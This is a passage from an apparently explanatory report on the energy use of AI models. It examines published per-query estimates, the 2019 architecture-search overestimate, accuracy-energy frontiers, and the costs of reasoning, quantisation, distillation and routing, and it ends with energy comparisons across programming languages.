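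A fitted formula can also fail on long inputs. When Caravaca and colleagues gave a small model 50,000 tokens of input, the stored context filled the memory, and batching no longer saved much energy per request. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that existing estimates generally neglect input length. It fits simpler formulas whose terms correspond to steps in the model's computation, which makes it easier to see why an estimate is high.

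Caravaca and colleagues measured only the GPUs, because they rented virtual machines on Google Cloud and had no access to the other sensors. They cite a finding that the processor, memory and disk use about 12% of the energy. But the missing share can be much larger, since working accelerators used only 58% of the total in Google's fleet.

According to the text, the largest test, of Llama 405B, ran on A100 chips, but a table gives the same 21.7 watt-hours for H100s, along with 0.35 watt-hours per prompt when batched. Dividing the 60.4 watt-hours for 100 prompts by the 29.4 seconds gives about 460 watts per chip. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, so the table is probably right. All three researchers work at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, and two also list a company, Hiili S.L., as an affiliation.

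### The architecture search of 2019

In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, one of the first studies to estimate the carbon emissions of language models. Its most quoted figure was 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of an American car, including its fuel. This is the best-known failed estimate in the field. It relied on a stand-in machine and a misunderstanding of the work that machine did.

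The figure was for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a good one. Google had used the search to produce the Evolved Transformer, a translation model, and had published the number of training steps but not the energy. Strubell and colleagues calculated that the steps would take about 274,000 hours on a machine with eight P100 GPUs. They multiplied this by the machine's power draw of about 1.5 kilowatts and by an average PUE of 1.58, which gave 656 megawatt-hours, and then converted the energy to emissions using the average carbon intensity of the US grid.

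Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues published the correction in 2021, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. According to them, the search had used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes. The 2019 estimate was 88 times too high, for two reasons:

- **The size of the models.** Strubell and colleagues assumed that the search trained full-size models. It actually tried out designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the successful ones. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high.
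- **The machines.** Google had used its own TPU chips in an efficient data centre, not P100 GPUs in an average one. This added a further factor of about five.

The biggest error was in the description of what the computers had done, which preceded any estimate of their power use. The carbon intensity was almost right, at a little over 430 grams per kilowatt-hour in both calculations. The PUE didn't matter much either, since even a perfect data centre would have reduced the estimate by only 37%.

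Most of Patterson's co-authors worked for Google, and one of them had led the search, so they had an interest in a lower figure. They were also the only ones with access to the records. Strubell and colleagues had made a reasonable estimate from what Google had published. The episode shows the need for companies to disclose more data as much as the need for caution in making estimates.

Readers then made the error worse by quoting the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single model. Patterson and colleagues later estimated that training the finished Evolved Transformer emitted 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less. The larger figure was for the architecture search, which happens once and produces a result that many training runs can use.

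### What a typical query uses

In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Adolf quotes Altman's comparison, "about what an oven would use in a little over one second". Altman did not say which models or equipment the figure covered, how long the answers were, or whether anyone had measured it. He has the best access to the data but also a strong interest in reporting a low number.

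The most detailed outside check is *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, published in *Joule* in 2026. They divided power by throughput, as in the 12-kilowatt example, but put a range on each input. They used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE and calculating the energy for each. The server held eight H100 chips (ten for the largest model) and typically drew 70% of its maximum power. Throughput came from Nvidia's benchmarks of fully loaded servers.

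For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median energy use was 0.31 watt-hours per query, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the results) of 0.16 to 0.60. The median answer was 300 tokens long. Long reasoning answers, with a median of 5,000 tokens, used a median of 3.91 watt-hours, about 13 times as much, with an interquartile range of 2.15 to 7.05.

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that widely cited public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high, mainly because the estimates left out batching and efficient serving software. They include Alex de Vries's 2023 figure of 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT query and the IEA's figure of about 1.25 watt-hours for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model for which the simulation gave 0.06.

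| Estimate | Energy per query | Basis | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | Not stated | OpenAI's chief executive |
| Epoch AI | 0.30 Wh | Operations and efficiency | An outside research group |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Simulation from vendor benchmarks | Microsoft employees |
| Caravaca and colleagues, Llama 405B | 0.35–0.60 Wh | GPU measurements with batching | University researchers, two with a company affiliation |

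These figures are close to each other and to the 0.24 watt-hours that Google measured for its median prompt, but some of the agreement is luck, because they cover different models, answer lengths and equipment. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, makes the same criticism of the companies' own disclosures, which differ in boundary, workload and unit. The agreement does support the order of magnitude. A short chatbot answer from a large, busy service in 2025 took a few tenths of a watt-hour, and it would be hard to reach 3 watt-hours without assuming that the operator wasted most of its hardware.

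The Microsoft simulation's most important assumption is that the server is fully loaded, which is reasonable for a popular chatbot but wrong for a company that runs its own copy for a few hundred employees. Oviedo and colleagues also held throughput constant for answers beyond 4,000 tokens, although it falls in practice, so the figure for long answers is probably too low. They fixed the prompt at 500 tokens and acknowledged that prompts of around 100,000 tokens would take substantially more energy. The estimate is therefore of little use for coding agents like the one Vartziotis and colleagues studied.

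As with Google's median prompt, multiplying the median by total traffic would underestimate total energy use. In the same study, a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours each, which is more than twice the median. Part of the difference comes from a factor of 1.31 that accounts for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the daily total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

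All the researchers declare that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI computing and has invested in OpenAI. A finding that critics overstated AI's energy use suits the company. However, the method and data are public, so a sceptic can change the inputs. The age of the models and chips, which date from 2025 or earlier, is a better reason to hesitate before applying the figure of 0.31 watt-hours to a service running now.

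### CLEER and the closed models

A single figure per query is no help to someone choosing between particular closed models. No AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released an estimation method for this purpose, called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). It works as follows:

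1. **Testing.** The team measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens. They varied the hardware, the batch size and the serving setup to imitate real services.
2. **Mapping.** They matched each closed model to the open models whose observed performance was closest.
3. **Projection.** They placed the closed model on the power curves measured for those open models, which gives an energy per token.
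4. **Distribution.** The name of this last step suggests that it turns the result into a range of plausible values.

Saporiti (2026) writes in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an article for the data section of an Italian newspaper, that the performance in the second step is mainly speed. The method therefore still relies on a stand-in, though a better-chosen one, and its varied batch sizes address the main criticism of earlier benchmarks.

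Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* applies the energy per token to chat and agent sessions drawn from public records of real use. It assigns every model the same number of tokens, so it underestimates the relative energy use of models that write longer answers. For the same task, estimated energy varied more than 30-fold between models. On average, companies' most capable tiers used nearly four times as much energy as their light ones. With the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session used more than 100 times as much. Moving a task from an agent to a single chat question could therefore save about as much energy as switching from the most demanding model to the least demanding one.

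Most buyers already know a model's price, and it was a fair guide to which of two models would use less energy. The cheaper model had the lower estimated energy in about four comparisons out of five, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. The energy figures are CLEER's own estimates, though, so some of the apparent exceptions may be errors in CLEER.

Matching models by speed is the assumption most likely to cause such errors. A company can make a model faster by spreading it over more chips or by putting fewer users in each batch. Both changes raised the energy per token in Chung and colleagues' tests. The speed of a large model served this way could make it look like a smaller one that uses less energy.

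The team could not build open stand-ins for Google's Gemini models because outsiders have no accessible tool for measuring the energy of the TPUs that run them. Instead, they started from the accelerator energy that Google published for its median prompt and adjusted it using Gemini's observed performance, published TPU power data and assumptions about how Google deploys the models. They used a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty through. The dashboard's figures for Gemini and Claude therefore come from different methods, so a small difference between them means little. The team calibrated the estimates for other companies against the few disclosures available, so CLEER's agreement with those disclosures is not independent evidence that it is right.

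The dashboard's carbon figures cover the host server, idle capacity, cooling and the manufacture of hardware and buildings. The default setting is electricity from gas generators at the data centre, which emit 640 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour, two thirds more than the US average of 384. Users can change this setting, so anyone quoting a result should state which one they used.

Sasha Luccioni, who led the BLOOM study and formerly worked at Hugging Face, founded Sustainable AI Group with Boris Gamazaychikov, who was head of AI sustainability at Salesforce. The company advises businesses on measuring their AI footprint and invites them to contact it for model-specific factors, so it benefits if customers think the problem is important and its numbers are usable. It has published its technical report and dataset, so others can check the work. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap that AI companies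 who think the estimates are wrong should "prove it with some actual data", and CLEER can replace an estimate with a company's own measurement if one becomes available.

When Saporiti examined the data in October 2026, it did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anyone who needs a figure for a model that new has to use one for an older, related model. This is risky even within one company's range, as shown by the large gap between the estimates for Claude Opus 5 and the more powerful Claude Fable 5, which were both in the data.

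## Choosing a model: accuracy against energy

An energy figure is useful for choosing a model only alongside a measure of how well the model does the job. More accurate models tend to use more energy, but the extra energy needed to gain a percentage point of accuracy varies enormously, and some models are less accurate and use more energy than an available alternative.

### Why accuracy costs energy, and where it doesn't

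Developers raise accuracy mainly by making a model larger or by letting it write more before it answers. Both add computation to every case, including those a smaller model would have got right. If a model raises accuracy from 90% to 93% but uses ten times the energy per case, it gets three more answers right in every 100 and uses the extra energy on all 100. The remaining errors are usually harder to remove, so the next three percentage points tend to take more energy.

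Leguillier and colleagues trained 15 versions of a ResNet to judge whether two recordings come from the same speaker. They measured accuracy by the equal error rate, the error rate when the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. Increasing the number of layers from 200 to 419 quadrupled the training energy, from 223 to 896 kilowatt-hours, but lowered the average error only from 3.44% to 3.35%.

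Some of the extra energy did not improve accuracy. Quadrupling the number of channels per layer in a 50-layer network raised its training energy from 52 to 438 kilowatt-hours, and its error went from 3.75% to 3.77%. Moving layers from other parts of the original network into its second stage lowered the error to 3.65% for practically the same energy.

A model's size is also an imperfect guide to its energy use. A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token. Chung and colleagues found that an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion from the same family. In their earlier benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 Small could use less energy than the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini, because Mini's stored context takes three times as much memory, so it can serve fewer users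 at once.

On some tasks, the best small models do as well as the best large ones. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 language models on work typical of the German public sector. Gemma2 9B, a small model, scored highest at listing a document's main topics, but its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of the next six models, two of which were large. Large models still scored higher on average, at 0.610 against 0.494, because the small models varied much more. The weakest models wrote 20 to 60 times more than the task required, which used energy and lowered their scores.

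### Drawing the efficient frontier

A model is on the efficient frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other model is more accurate without using more energy, or uses less energy without being less accurate. You can find the frontier by sorting the models from lowest energy to highest and keeping each one that is more accurate than all those before it.

The table applies this to measurements from Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*. They ran nine open models on Nvidia A100 GPUs and subtracted idle power. The accuracy figures come from ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

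| Model | Energy per question | Accuracy | On the frontier? | Correct answers per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 56 J | 72.2% | Yes | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 66 J | 31.4% | No | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84 J | 66.5% | No | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 132 J | 72.7% | Yes | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 141 J | 87.1% | Yes | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 171 J | 80.3% | No | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 196 J | 80.3% | No | 4.1 |
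| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2,142 J | 93.2% | Yes | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3,308 J | 93.9% | Yes | 0.28 |

There is no reason to use four of the nine models for this task, because for each of them another model is more accurate and uses less energy. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is less accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B and uses more energy.

Two of the five remaining places are doubtful because they depend on leads that could easily be due to chance. Out of 472 questions, Qwen 2.5 3B answered only two more correctly than Gemma, and DeepSeek-R1 32B answered three more than the 8B version. Treating both pairs as ties leaves three serious candidates, at 56, 141 and 2,142 joules.

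A frontier applies only to the task and test conditions under which it was measured. In the same study, Qwen 2.5 7B solved only 26.2% of a set of hard reasoning puzzles. Anyone choosing a model should therefore measure the candidates on a few hundred of their own cases, all on the same machine.

Differences in the electricity supply can distort a frontier that plots accuracy against carbon emissions, as they distorted the ranking of BLOOM and OPT. In Leguillier and colleagues' results, training the 101-layer network used 135 kilowatt-hours and emitted 4.3 kilograms of CO2 equivalent, while training the more accurate 200-layer network used 223 kilowatt-hours but emitted 3.1 kilograms. The 101-layer network would therefore drop off a frontier based on carbon.

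They recommend the standard 34-layer and 50-layer networks for general use, but neither is on the frontier for training energy, so it is worth going through the whole list. A half-width version of the 50-layer network had an error of 3.89% and used 40 kilowatt-hours, compared with 3.90% and 46 kilowatt-hours for the 34-layer network. Another version, with more of its layers in the third stage, had an error of 3.68% and used 49 kilowatt-hours, compared with 3.75% and 52 kilowatt-hours for the standard 50-layer network. These margins are small enough that repeating the experiment might reverse them.

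### What step-by-step reasoning costs

The big jump in the table, from 141 to 2,142 joules, comes from DeepSeek-R1 writing out its reasoning before it answers, which makes its output much longer.

*Energy costs of communicating with AI* (Dauner and Socher, 2025) compared 14 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, some with reasoning and some without. Each model answered the same 500 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The questions covered philosophy, world history, international law and two kinds of mathematics. Dauner and Socher measured the energy used on an A100 GPU and converted it to emissions at 480 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so the models rank the same by emissions as by energy.

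| Model | Accuracy | CO2 equivalent for 1,000 answers | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 32.9% | 28 g | 0.06 Wh |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77.6% | 427 g | 0.89 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78.9% | 2,042 g | 4.26 Wh |
| Cogito 70B, reasoning on | 84.9% | 1,341 g | 2.79 Wh |

Cogito is more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 70B and uses a third less energy, so DeepSeek-R1 70B is not on the frontier. The article describes Cogito's 84.9% accuracy as a 7.6% improvement, in one passage over the same model without reasoning and in another over DeepSeek-R1 70B. Only the DeepSeek comparison fits the numbers, with a gain of 6 percentage points, or 7.6% in relative terms.

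Cogito can run with reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner test of reasoning's effect. On the multiple-choice questions, switching it on raised emissions 50-fold, from 8.2 to 412 grams. Much of that increase came from the test's rules, which limited the standard mode to one-word answers. When the models answered in their own words, reasoning raised emissions four- to sixfold, and Cogito's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.8%, or 12 more correct answers out of 500.

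An 80-gigabyte A100 can't hold 70 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each. The large models must have run at lower precision or with some parameters outside the GPU, so the absolute energy figures may not apply to a normal service.

Other studies give very different costs for reasoning, mostly because they compare it with different things.

| Source | Comparison | Energy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
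| AI Energy Score, average | Different models, reasoning on or off | 30 times |
| AI Energy Score, SmolLM3-3B | One model, on or off | 697 times |
| ML.ENERGY, average | Hard problems with reasoning, chat without | 25 times |
| MÖVE | Reasoning and ordinary models of similar size | 1.7 to 14.3 times |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | One model, same mathematics problems | 1.2 to 1.8 times |

AI Energy Score, the Hugging Face and Salesforce benchmark, began covering reasoning in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that models with reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average as those without it, the same figure as in the project's announcement. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported 100 times for the same study.

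Some individual models show a much larger effect. On the leaderboard, SmolLM3-3B uses 18 watt-hours per 1,000 queries for ordinary text generation and 12,791 for reasoning. A ratio that large is possible only if the ordinary answers are very short.

ML.ENERGY, the project behind Chung and colleagues' benchmarks, added reasoning tasks to its leaderboard in February 2026 (ML.ENERGY, *Release*, 2026). Chung and colleagues report that solving a problem with reasoning used 4,625 joules on average, while a chat reply without reasoning used 184. The problems were also harder than the chats, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the 25-fold difference.

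*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested a model on the same problems, changing only whether reasoning was on or off. Turning it on raised energy per problem from 178 to 313 kilojoules on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 44 to 54 kilojoules on an easier set. The energy per token hardly changed, so the increase came from longer output. The effect was small because the model wrote almost 6,000 tokens per AIME problem even with reasoning off, probably working through the problem in its answer.

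The proportion by which reasoning increases energy use therefore depends heavily on how long the answer would have been without it. Reasoning can multiply the energy needed to sort emails into folders by hundreds, because a one-word answer is enough, but it may less than double the energy needed for a long proof. A small model can also use more energy than its size suggests if it reasons by default. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that a model with only 0.8 billion parameters used about ten times as much energy per prompt as similar models, because it reasons unless the user turns this off.

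### Smaller and more specialised models

Many jobs don't need a chatbot. In 2023, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell compared 88 models in *Power Hungry Processing* and found that general-purpose models used far more energy than models trained for a single task, even when the models had a similar number of parameters.

In the AI Energy Score measurements of 2025, a small classifier based on DistilBERT used 0.22 watt-hours to judge whether 1,000 texts were positive or negative. T5-11B, a general text model with 11 billion parameters, used 27.8 watt-hours, or 126 times as much. To find the answer to a question in a given passage, T5-11B used about 740 times as much energy as a small specialist model. These figures show the possible energy saving, but the leaderboard doesn't list accuracy, so they don't show whether the small model is good enough. A specialist model also needs training data for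 its one task and can't be used for anything else.

MÖVE includes both quality scores and energy figures, although the energy figures are EcoLogits estimates, not measurements. For summaries, Mistral Large 3 had the best score, 0.780, at 57.8 watt-hours per query. GPT-4o Mini scored 0.770 at 2.1 watt-hours, so Mistral Large 3 used 27 times as much energy for a score 0.01 higher. EcoLogits had to assume GPT-4o Mini's size because OpenAI hasn't disclosed it, so the true ratio could be very different.

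The result for question answering is more reliable because the models' sizes are public. Gemma2 9B scored 0.693 against 0.704 for the leader, Mistral Large 2.1, and used about an eighth of the energy. Small models as a group did worse on this task, averaging 0.606 against 0.694 for large ones, so choosing a small model saves energy without much loss of accuracy only if the buyer tests several and picks a good one. CLEER's estimates for closed models differ more than 30-fold for the same task, which suggests that the choice matters there too.

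In classical machine learning, where models are small and people often train them from scratch, using less training data can also save energy. In *Data-Centric Green AI*, Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained six kinds of algorithm on 5,574 text messages. Removing some of the messages, or some of the features used to describe each message, cut energy use by up to 92%, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Switching algorithms cut it by up to a factor of 100.

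The absolute savings were tiny because there were so few messages, but the method is worth trying on a job that retrains every night on millions of records. A simple test is to train on 10%, 30% and 100% of the data and see where accuracy stops rising. The records left out must be chosen at random, or the model may lose the rare cases that matter most.

### Lower numerical precision

A computer can store each parameter in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits reduces the data fetched from memory and simplifies the arithmetic, but makes each number less exact. Reducing the precision of a trained model is called quantisation.

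Going from 32 bits to 16 often saves energy with little or no loss of accuracy. Leguillier and colleagues ran five of their speaker-recognition networks at both precisions on the same test, and the error rate changed by less than 0.01 percentage points. Their text reports average energy savings of 25–35%, while the individual results in their table range from 21% for the smallest network to 38% for the 101-layer one. Two of the networks used less energy at 16 bits even though they ran slightly longer, so running time alone would not have revealed the saving.

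Switching from 32 bits to 16 can also save enough energy to run a more accurate model. The 101-layer network at 16 bits used 3.13 kilowatt-hours for the whole test, with an error of 3.50%, while the 50-layer network at 32 bits used 3.11 kilowatt-hours, with an error of 3.81%.

Going from 16 bits to 8 doesn't always save energy. Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of language models at different batch sizes. With 8 to 16 requests in a batch, the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With 65 to 256 requests, it used less in 11 of 12, by a median of 11%. Converting numbers between formats takes extra work, and the chip's faster 8-bit arithmetic makes up for it only when the batch is large enough. A company running a model for a small office could therefore raise its energy use by switching to 8 bits. Chung and colleagues measured energy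 and speed but not accuracy, which the company would have to check separately.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher, on the kind of input the student will receive in use. The student can therefore be more accurate than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way.

AI Energy Score includes several distilled models. Distil-Whisper's large version uses 21.5 watt-hours per 1,000 queries to transcribe speech, 75% less than the 86.7 used by Whisper large-v3. It was distilled from the previous version of Whisper, which is about the same size as large-v3. Its developers, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, reported in 2023 that its word error rate was within one percentage point of that previous version's on unfamiliar kinds of recording. Other distilled models save less. A distilled version of BART, a model that summarises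 news, uses 27% less energy than the original, and a distilled GPT-2 uses 39% less.

Distillation can also raise energy use. DeepSeek trained the smaller R1 models on reasoning written by its full-size R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The distilled 8B model uses far less energy than the full-size R1, but it also learned to produce long outputs. In Siddiqui and colleagues' table, it uses 11 times as much energy as Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, so whether it saves energy depends on which model it replaces.

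The training has to pay for itself:

**queries to break even = energy used for distillation ÷ energy saved per query**

If distillation takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours and the student model saves 0.2 watt-hours per query, the project breaks even after 5 million queries. That takes five days for a service with a million queries a day, but 500 days for one with 10,000. If the owner of the smaller service replaces the student after a year, it will have saved 730 kilowatt-hours, 270 less than distillation used.

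The 1,000 kilowatt-hours must include the energy the teacher used to generate the training examples and the energy used in any failed attempts. The saving per query must also allow for the student's mistakes. If 5% of users are dissatisfied and ask the teacher again, at 0.3 watt-hours a time, the average saving falls to 0.185 watt-hours and the break-even point rises to 5.4 million queries.

### Rules for deciding

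The frontier rules out the bad choices but can still leave several models to choose from. A common rule is to set a minimum accuracy and take the model that meets it with the least energy. This is easy to explain and suits jobs with a real minimum, such as one set by a contract or a safety standard. If the minimum is arbitrary, the choice of model can be too. In the science-question table, raising the minimum from 87% to 88% changes the choice from Qwen 2.5 7B, which uses 141 joules, to DeepSeek-R1 8B, which uses 15 times as much.

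Accuracy per joule combines both measures in one number, but it is a bad rule for choosing a model because it can favor inaccurate models that use little energy. In the last column of the table, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which is wrong more than two thirds of the time, scores slightly higher than Phi-3 Mini, which gets 80% right, and 11 times as high as DeepSeek-R1 8B, which gets 93% right. A program that guessed at random among four answers would be right a quarter of the time. If each guess took a hundredth of a joule, it would give 25,000 correct answers per kilojoule, nearly 2,000 times as many as the highest-scoring real model.

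Using the ratio means assuming that a wrong answer does no harm beyond wasting electricity. That is reasonable only in unusual cases, such as generating many candidate solutions when an automatic test that needs little computation can pick out the right one.

Energy per error avoided is more useful, because it compares two models and prices the difference:

**energy per error avoided = extra energy per 1,000 cases ÷ fewer errors per 1,000 cases**

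Suppose a larger model raises accuracy from 90% to 92% and uses 9 watt-hours more per 1,000 cases. Errors fall from 100 to 80, so avoiding each error takes 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45 watt-hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of an error. A 45-watt laptop uses 0.45 watt-hours in 36 seconds, so if someone would spend longer than that at the laptop correcting an error, the larger model saves energy overall, as well as the person's time. If the error is a film recommendation that the viewer ignores, it does almost no harm and the smaller model is the better choice.

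Under this rule, the energy needed per error avoided rises steeply across the three serious candidates in the science-question table. Moving from Gemma to Qwen 2.5 7B takes 0.16 watt-hours per error avoided. Moving from Qwen to DeepSeek-R1 8B takes 9.1 watt-hours, about what a laptop uses in 12 minutes. Moving on to the 32B version takes 46 watt-hours, if its lead of three questions is real. It makes sense to keep moving up the frontier as long as avoiding an error is worth more than the energy the next step takes to avoid it. Errors often differ in seriousness, so a clinic might count a missed illness as a hundred false alarms before dividing the extra energy by the number of errors avoided.

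### Routing easy cases to a small model

These rules all choose one model for every case, whereas a router sends each case to a model that suits it. In an example from Siddiqui and colleagues, three models had to average three guesses about a jar of jelly beans. Qwen 2.5 0.5B got it right with 82 joules and DeepSeek-R1 8B with 2,864, while Llama 3.1 8B used 638 and got it wrong. A perfect router would have chosen Qwen, which used 97% less energy than DeepSeek on this question.

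The average energy with two models is:

**average energy = router + (1 − share sent to large model) × small model + share × large model**

If a router sends 30% of the science questions to DeepSeek-R1 8B and the rest to Qwen 2.5 7B, each answer takes 741 joules on average, 65% less than using DeepSeek for everything. But choosing the 30% at random would use the same energy and get 88.9% of the answers right. A router is useful only if it is more accurate than random selection by enough to justify the energy the router itself uses.

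Siddiqui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model as a router and tested it, along with several published methods, on 913 questions from seven benchmarks. Their main finding was that it was nearly as accurate as the UniRoute method, while the models it selected used 23% less energy. As a further check, the last column below shows the result of mixing the two single-model policies at random to use the same energy as each router.

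| Policy | Accuracy | Energy per question | Random mixture at the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B for everything | 64.0% | 282 J | – |
| Their trained router | 60.9% | 1,692 J | 69.5% |
| UniRoute | 61.8% | 2,192 J | 71.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 79.0% | 3,698 J | 77.4% |
| The pool's medium model for everything | 79.1% | 4,128 J | – |

The trained router did worse than Qwen 2.5 7B alone and used six times the energy. Only the nearest-neighbour method, which picks the model that made the fewest errors on similar training questions, beat the random mixture. It nearly matched the medium model, apparently DeepSeek-R1 8B, and used 10% less energy. The energy figures leave out the energy used by the routers themselves, so all of the routers compare slightly less well than the figures suggest.

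Siddiqui and colleagues reply that the average hides Qwen's weakness on the reasoning puzzles, where their trained router got 52.4% right and Qwen 26.2%. This is a good reason not to use Qwen alone for work that contains many such puzzles. But the nearest-neighbour router got 69.7% of them right, so the puzzles are a reason to choose the trained router only if the nearest-neighbour router would use too much energy.

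Routing works best when hard cases are rare and easy to recognise. In these tests, competition-style mathematics made up 13% of the questions but accounted for more than half of the energy used with the trained router. A simple rule that recognised mathematics problems could therefore control most of the energy use without a language model making the decision.

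## Choosing a programming language

The code that trains and runs a machine learning model is usually written in Python, which has a reputation for wasting energy. Much of that reputation comes from a single table published in 2017.

Languages differ in how their programs run on the processor. For C, C++ and Rust, a compiler translates the whole program into the processor's own instructions before it runs. Python's usual interpreter, CPython, works through the program while it runs. To add two numbers, compiled C needs about one instruction, while CPython has to check what kind of values they are, find the matching addition routine and create a new object for the answer. Java and C# programs run on a virtual machine, which translates the parts that run most often into processor instructions as it goes, a technique called just-in-time (JIT) compilation.

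### The ranking of 27 languages

Pereira, Couto and colleagues (2017) published the table in *Energy Efficiency across Programming Languages*. They took programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a website that collects solutions to small programming problems and compares their speed. For each of ten problems, such as simulating a physical system or searching DNA sequences, they picked the fastest solution in each language. They ran each solution ten times on a desktop computer and measured the processor and memory's energy use with Intel's RAPL counters.

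The overall ranking uses nine of the problems. Part of it appears below, with average power calculated as energy divided by time.

| Language | Energy (C = 1) | Running time (C = 1) | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 29 W |
| Rust | 1.03 | 1.04 | 28 W |
| C++ | 1.34 | 1.56 | 25 W |
| Java | 1.98 | 1.89 | 30 W |
| JavaScript | 4.45 | 6.52 | 20 W |
| TypeScript | 21.50 | 46.20 | 13 W |
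| Lua | 45.98 | 82.91 | 16 W |
| Python | 75.88 | 71.90 | 30 W |
| Perl | 79.58 | 65.79 | 35 W |

Compiled languages averaged 120 joules per problem, virtual-machine languages 576 and interpreted languages 2,365. Interpreted languages used about 20 times as much energy as compiled ones and took about 17 times as long, so running time accounts for nearly all of the difference in energy.

Python's factor of 76 is an average over very different programs. On the three problems the paper prints in full, Python used 38, 45 and 59 times as much energy as C, so the factor must have been higher than 76 on some of the others.

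Because average power varied, Pereira and colleagues concluded that a faster language does not always use less energy. They also wrote that for someone who cares only about time and energy, "it is almost always possible to choose the best language". In a longer paper, *Ranking programming languages by energy efficiency*, Pereira, Couto and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with nine tasks from Rosetta Code, a collection of programs written for teaching. Only one language changed place in the ranking.

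The ranking spread far beyond universities. Van Kempen and colleagues counted more than 800 citations by October 2025 and collected examples from industry. In a 2023 keynote, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said there was "no reason why you should not be programming in Rust" if cost and sustainability were high priorities. At a 2022 conference on cloud software, speakers from Intel said that large applications could use up to 75 times as much energy in Python as in Rust. That figure came from programs 22 to 287 lines long. *Sustainable Scala* (2021), a post on the Scala language's website, repeated the results with a warning about interpreting benchmarks. Researchers still cite the ranking too, and *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) takes it as showing that language is a major factor in energy use.

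### Separating the language from the program

Van Kempen and colleagues asked how energy use would change if a programmer changed only the language. They drew a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In it, the language only limits which implementations are possible, meaning the compilers, interpreters and virtual machines that run it. The ranking instead suggests a single arrow from language to energy. In the researchers' diagram, the implementation affects running time. The program also affects running time, as well as how many processor cores are busy and how heavily it uses memory. Power depends mainly on the number of busy cores and much less on memory activity. Energy is power multiplied by time.

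The same program can run faster and use less energy under a different implementation of its language. LuaJIT, which uses JIT compilation, ran the same Lua programs about five times as fast as the standard interpreter and used correspondingly less energy. Upgrading an interpreter can also make a difference, since CPython 3.11 was 25% faster than 3.10.

They tested the diagram by running the programs in 11 languages and 13 implementations on one core at a fixed low clock speed. Power draw was 189.8 watts, give or take 0.5, whatever the language. If power is constant, a program that takes ten times as long uses ten times the energy, and the choice of language affects energy use only through running time.

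A difference of a watt or two between languages would be hard to notice in this test, because the 128-core server would have drawn much of its 190 watts with any program, or none. Stoico, Dragomir and Lago (2025) provide a better check in *An Empirical Study on the Performance and Energy Usage of Compiled Python*, because their server had only four cores and drew far less power. They ran Python programs with CPython and with eight other tools that compile some or all of the code. Mean energy varied by a factor of 26, from 0.64 to 16.87 kilojoules, but dividing each figure by its running time gives 10.3 to 11.1 watts, so power varied by only 8%. Both experiments fixed the clock speed and used one core. Van Kempen and colleagues add that phones, embedded systems and chips that mix fast and energy-efficient cores may behave differently, and they did not test GPUs. They published their code as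 *Energy Languages*, so others can repeat the power test on other machines.

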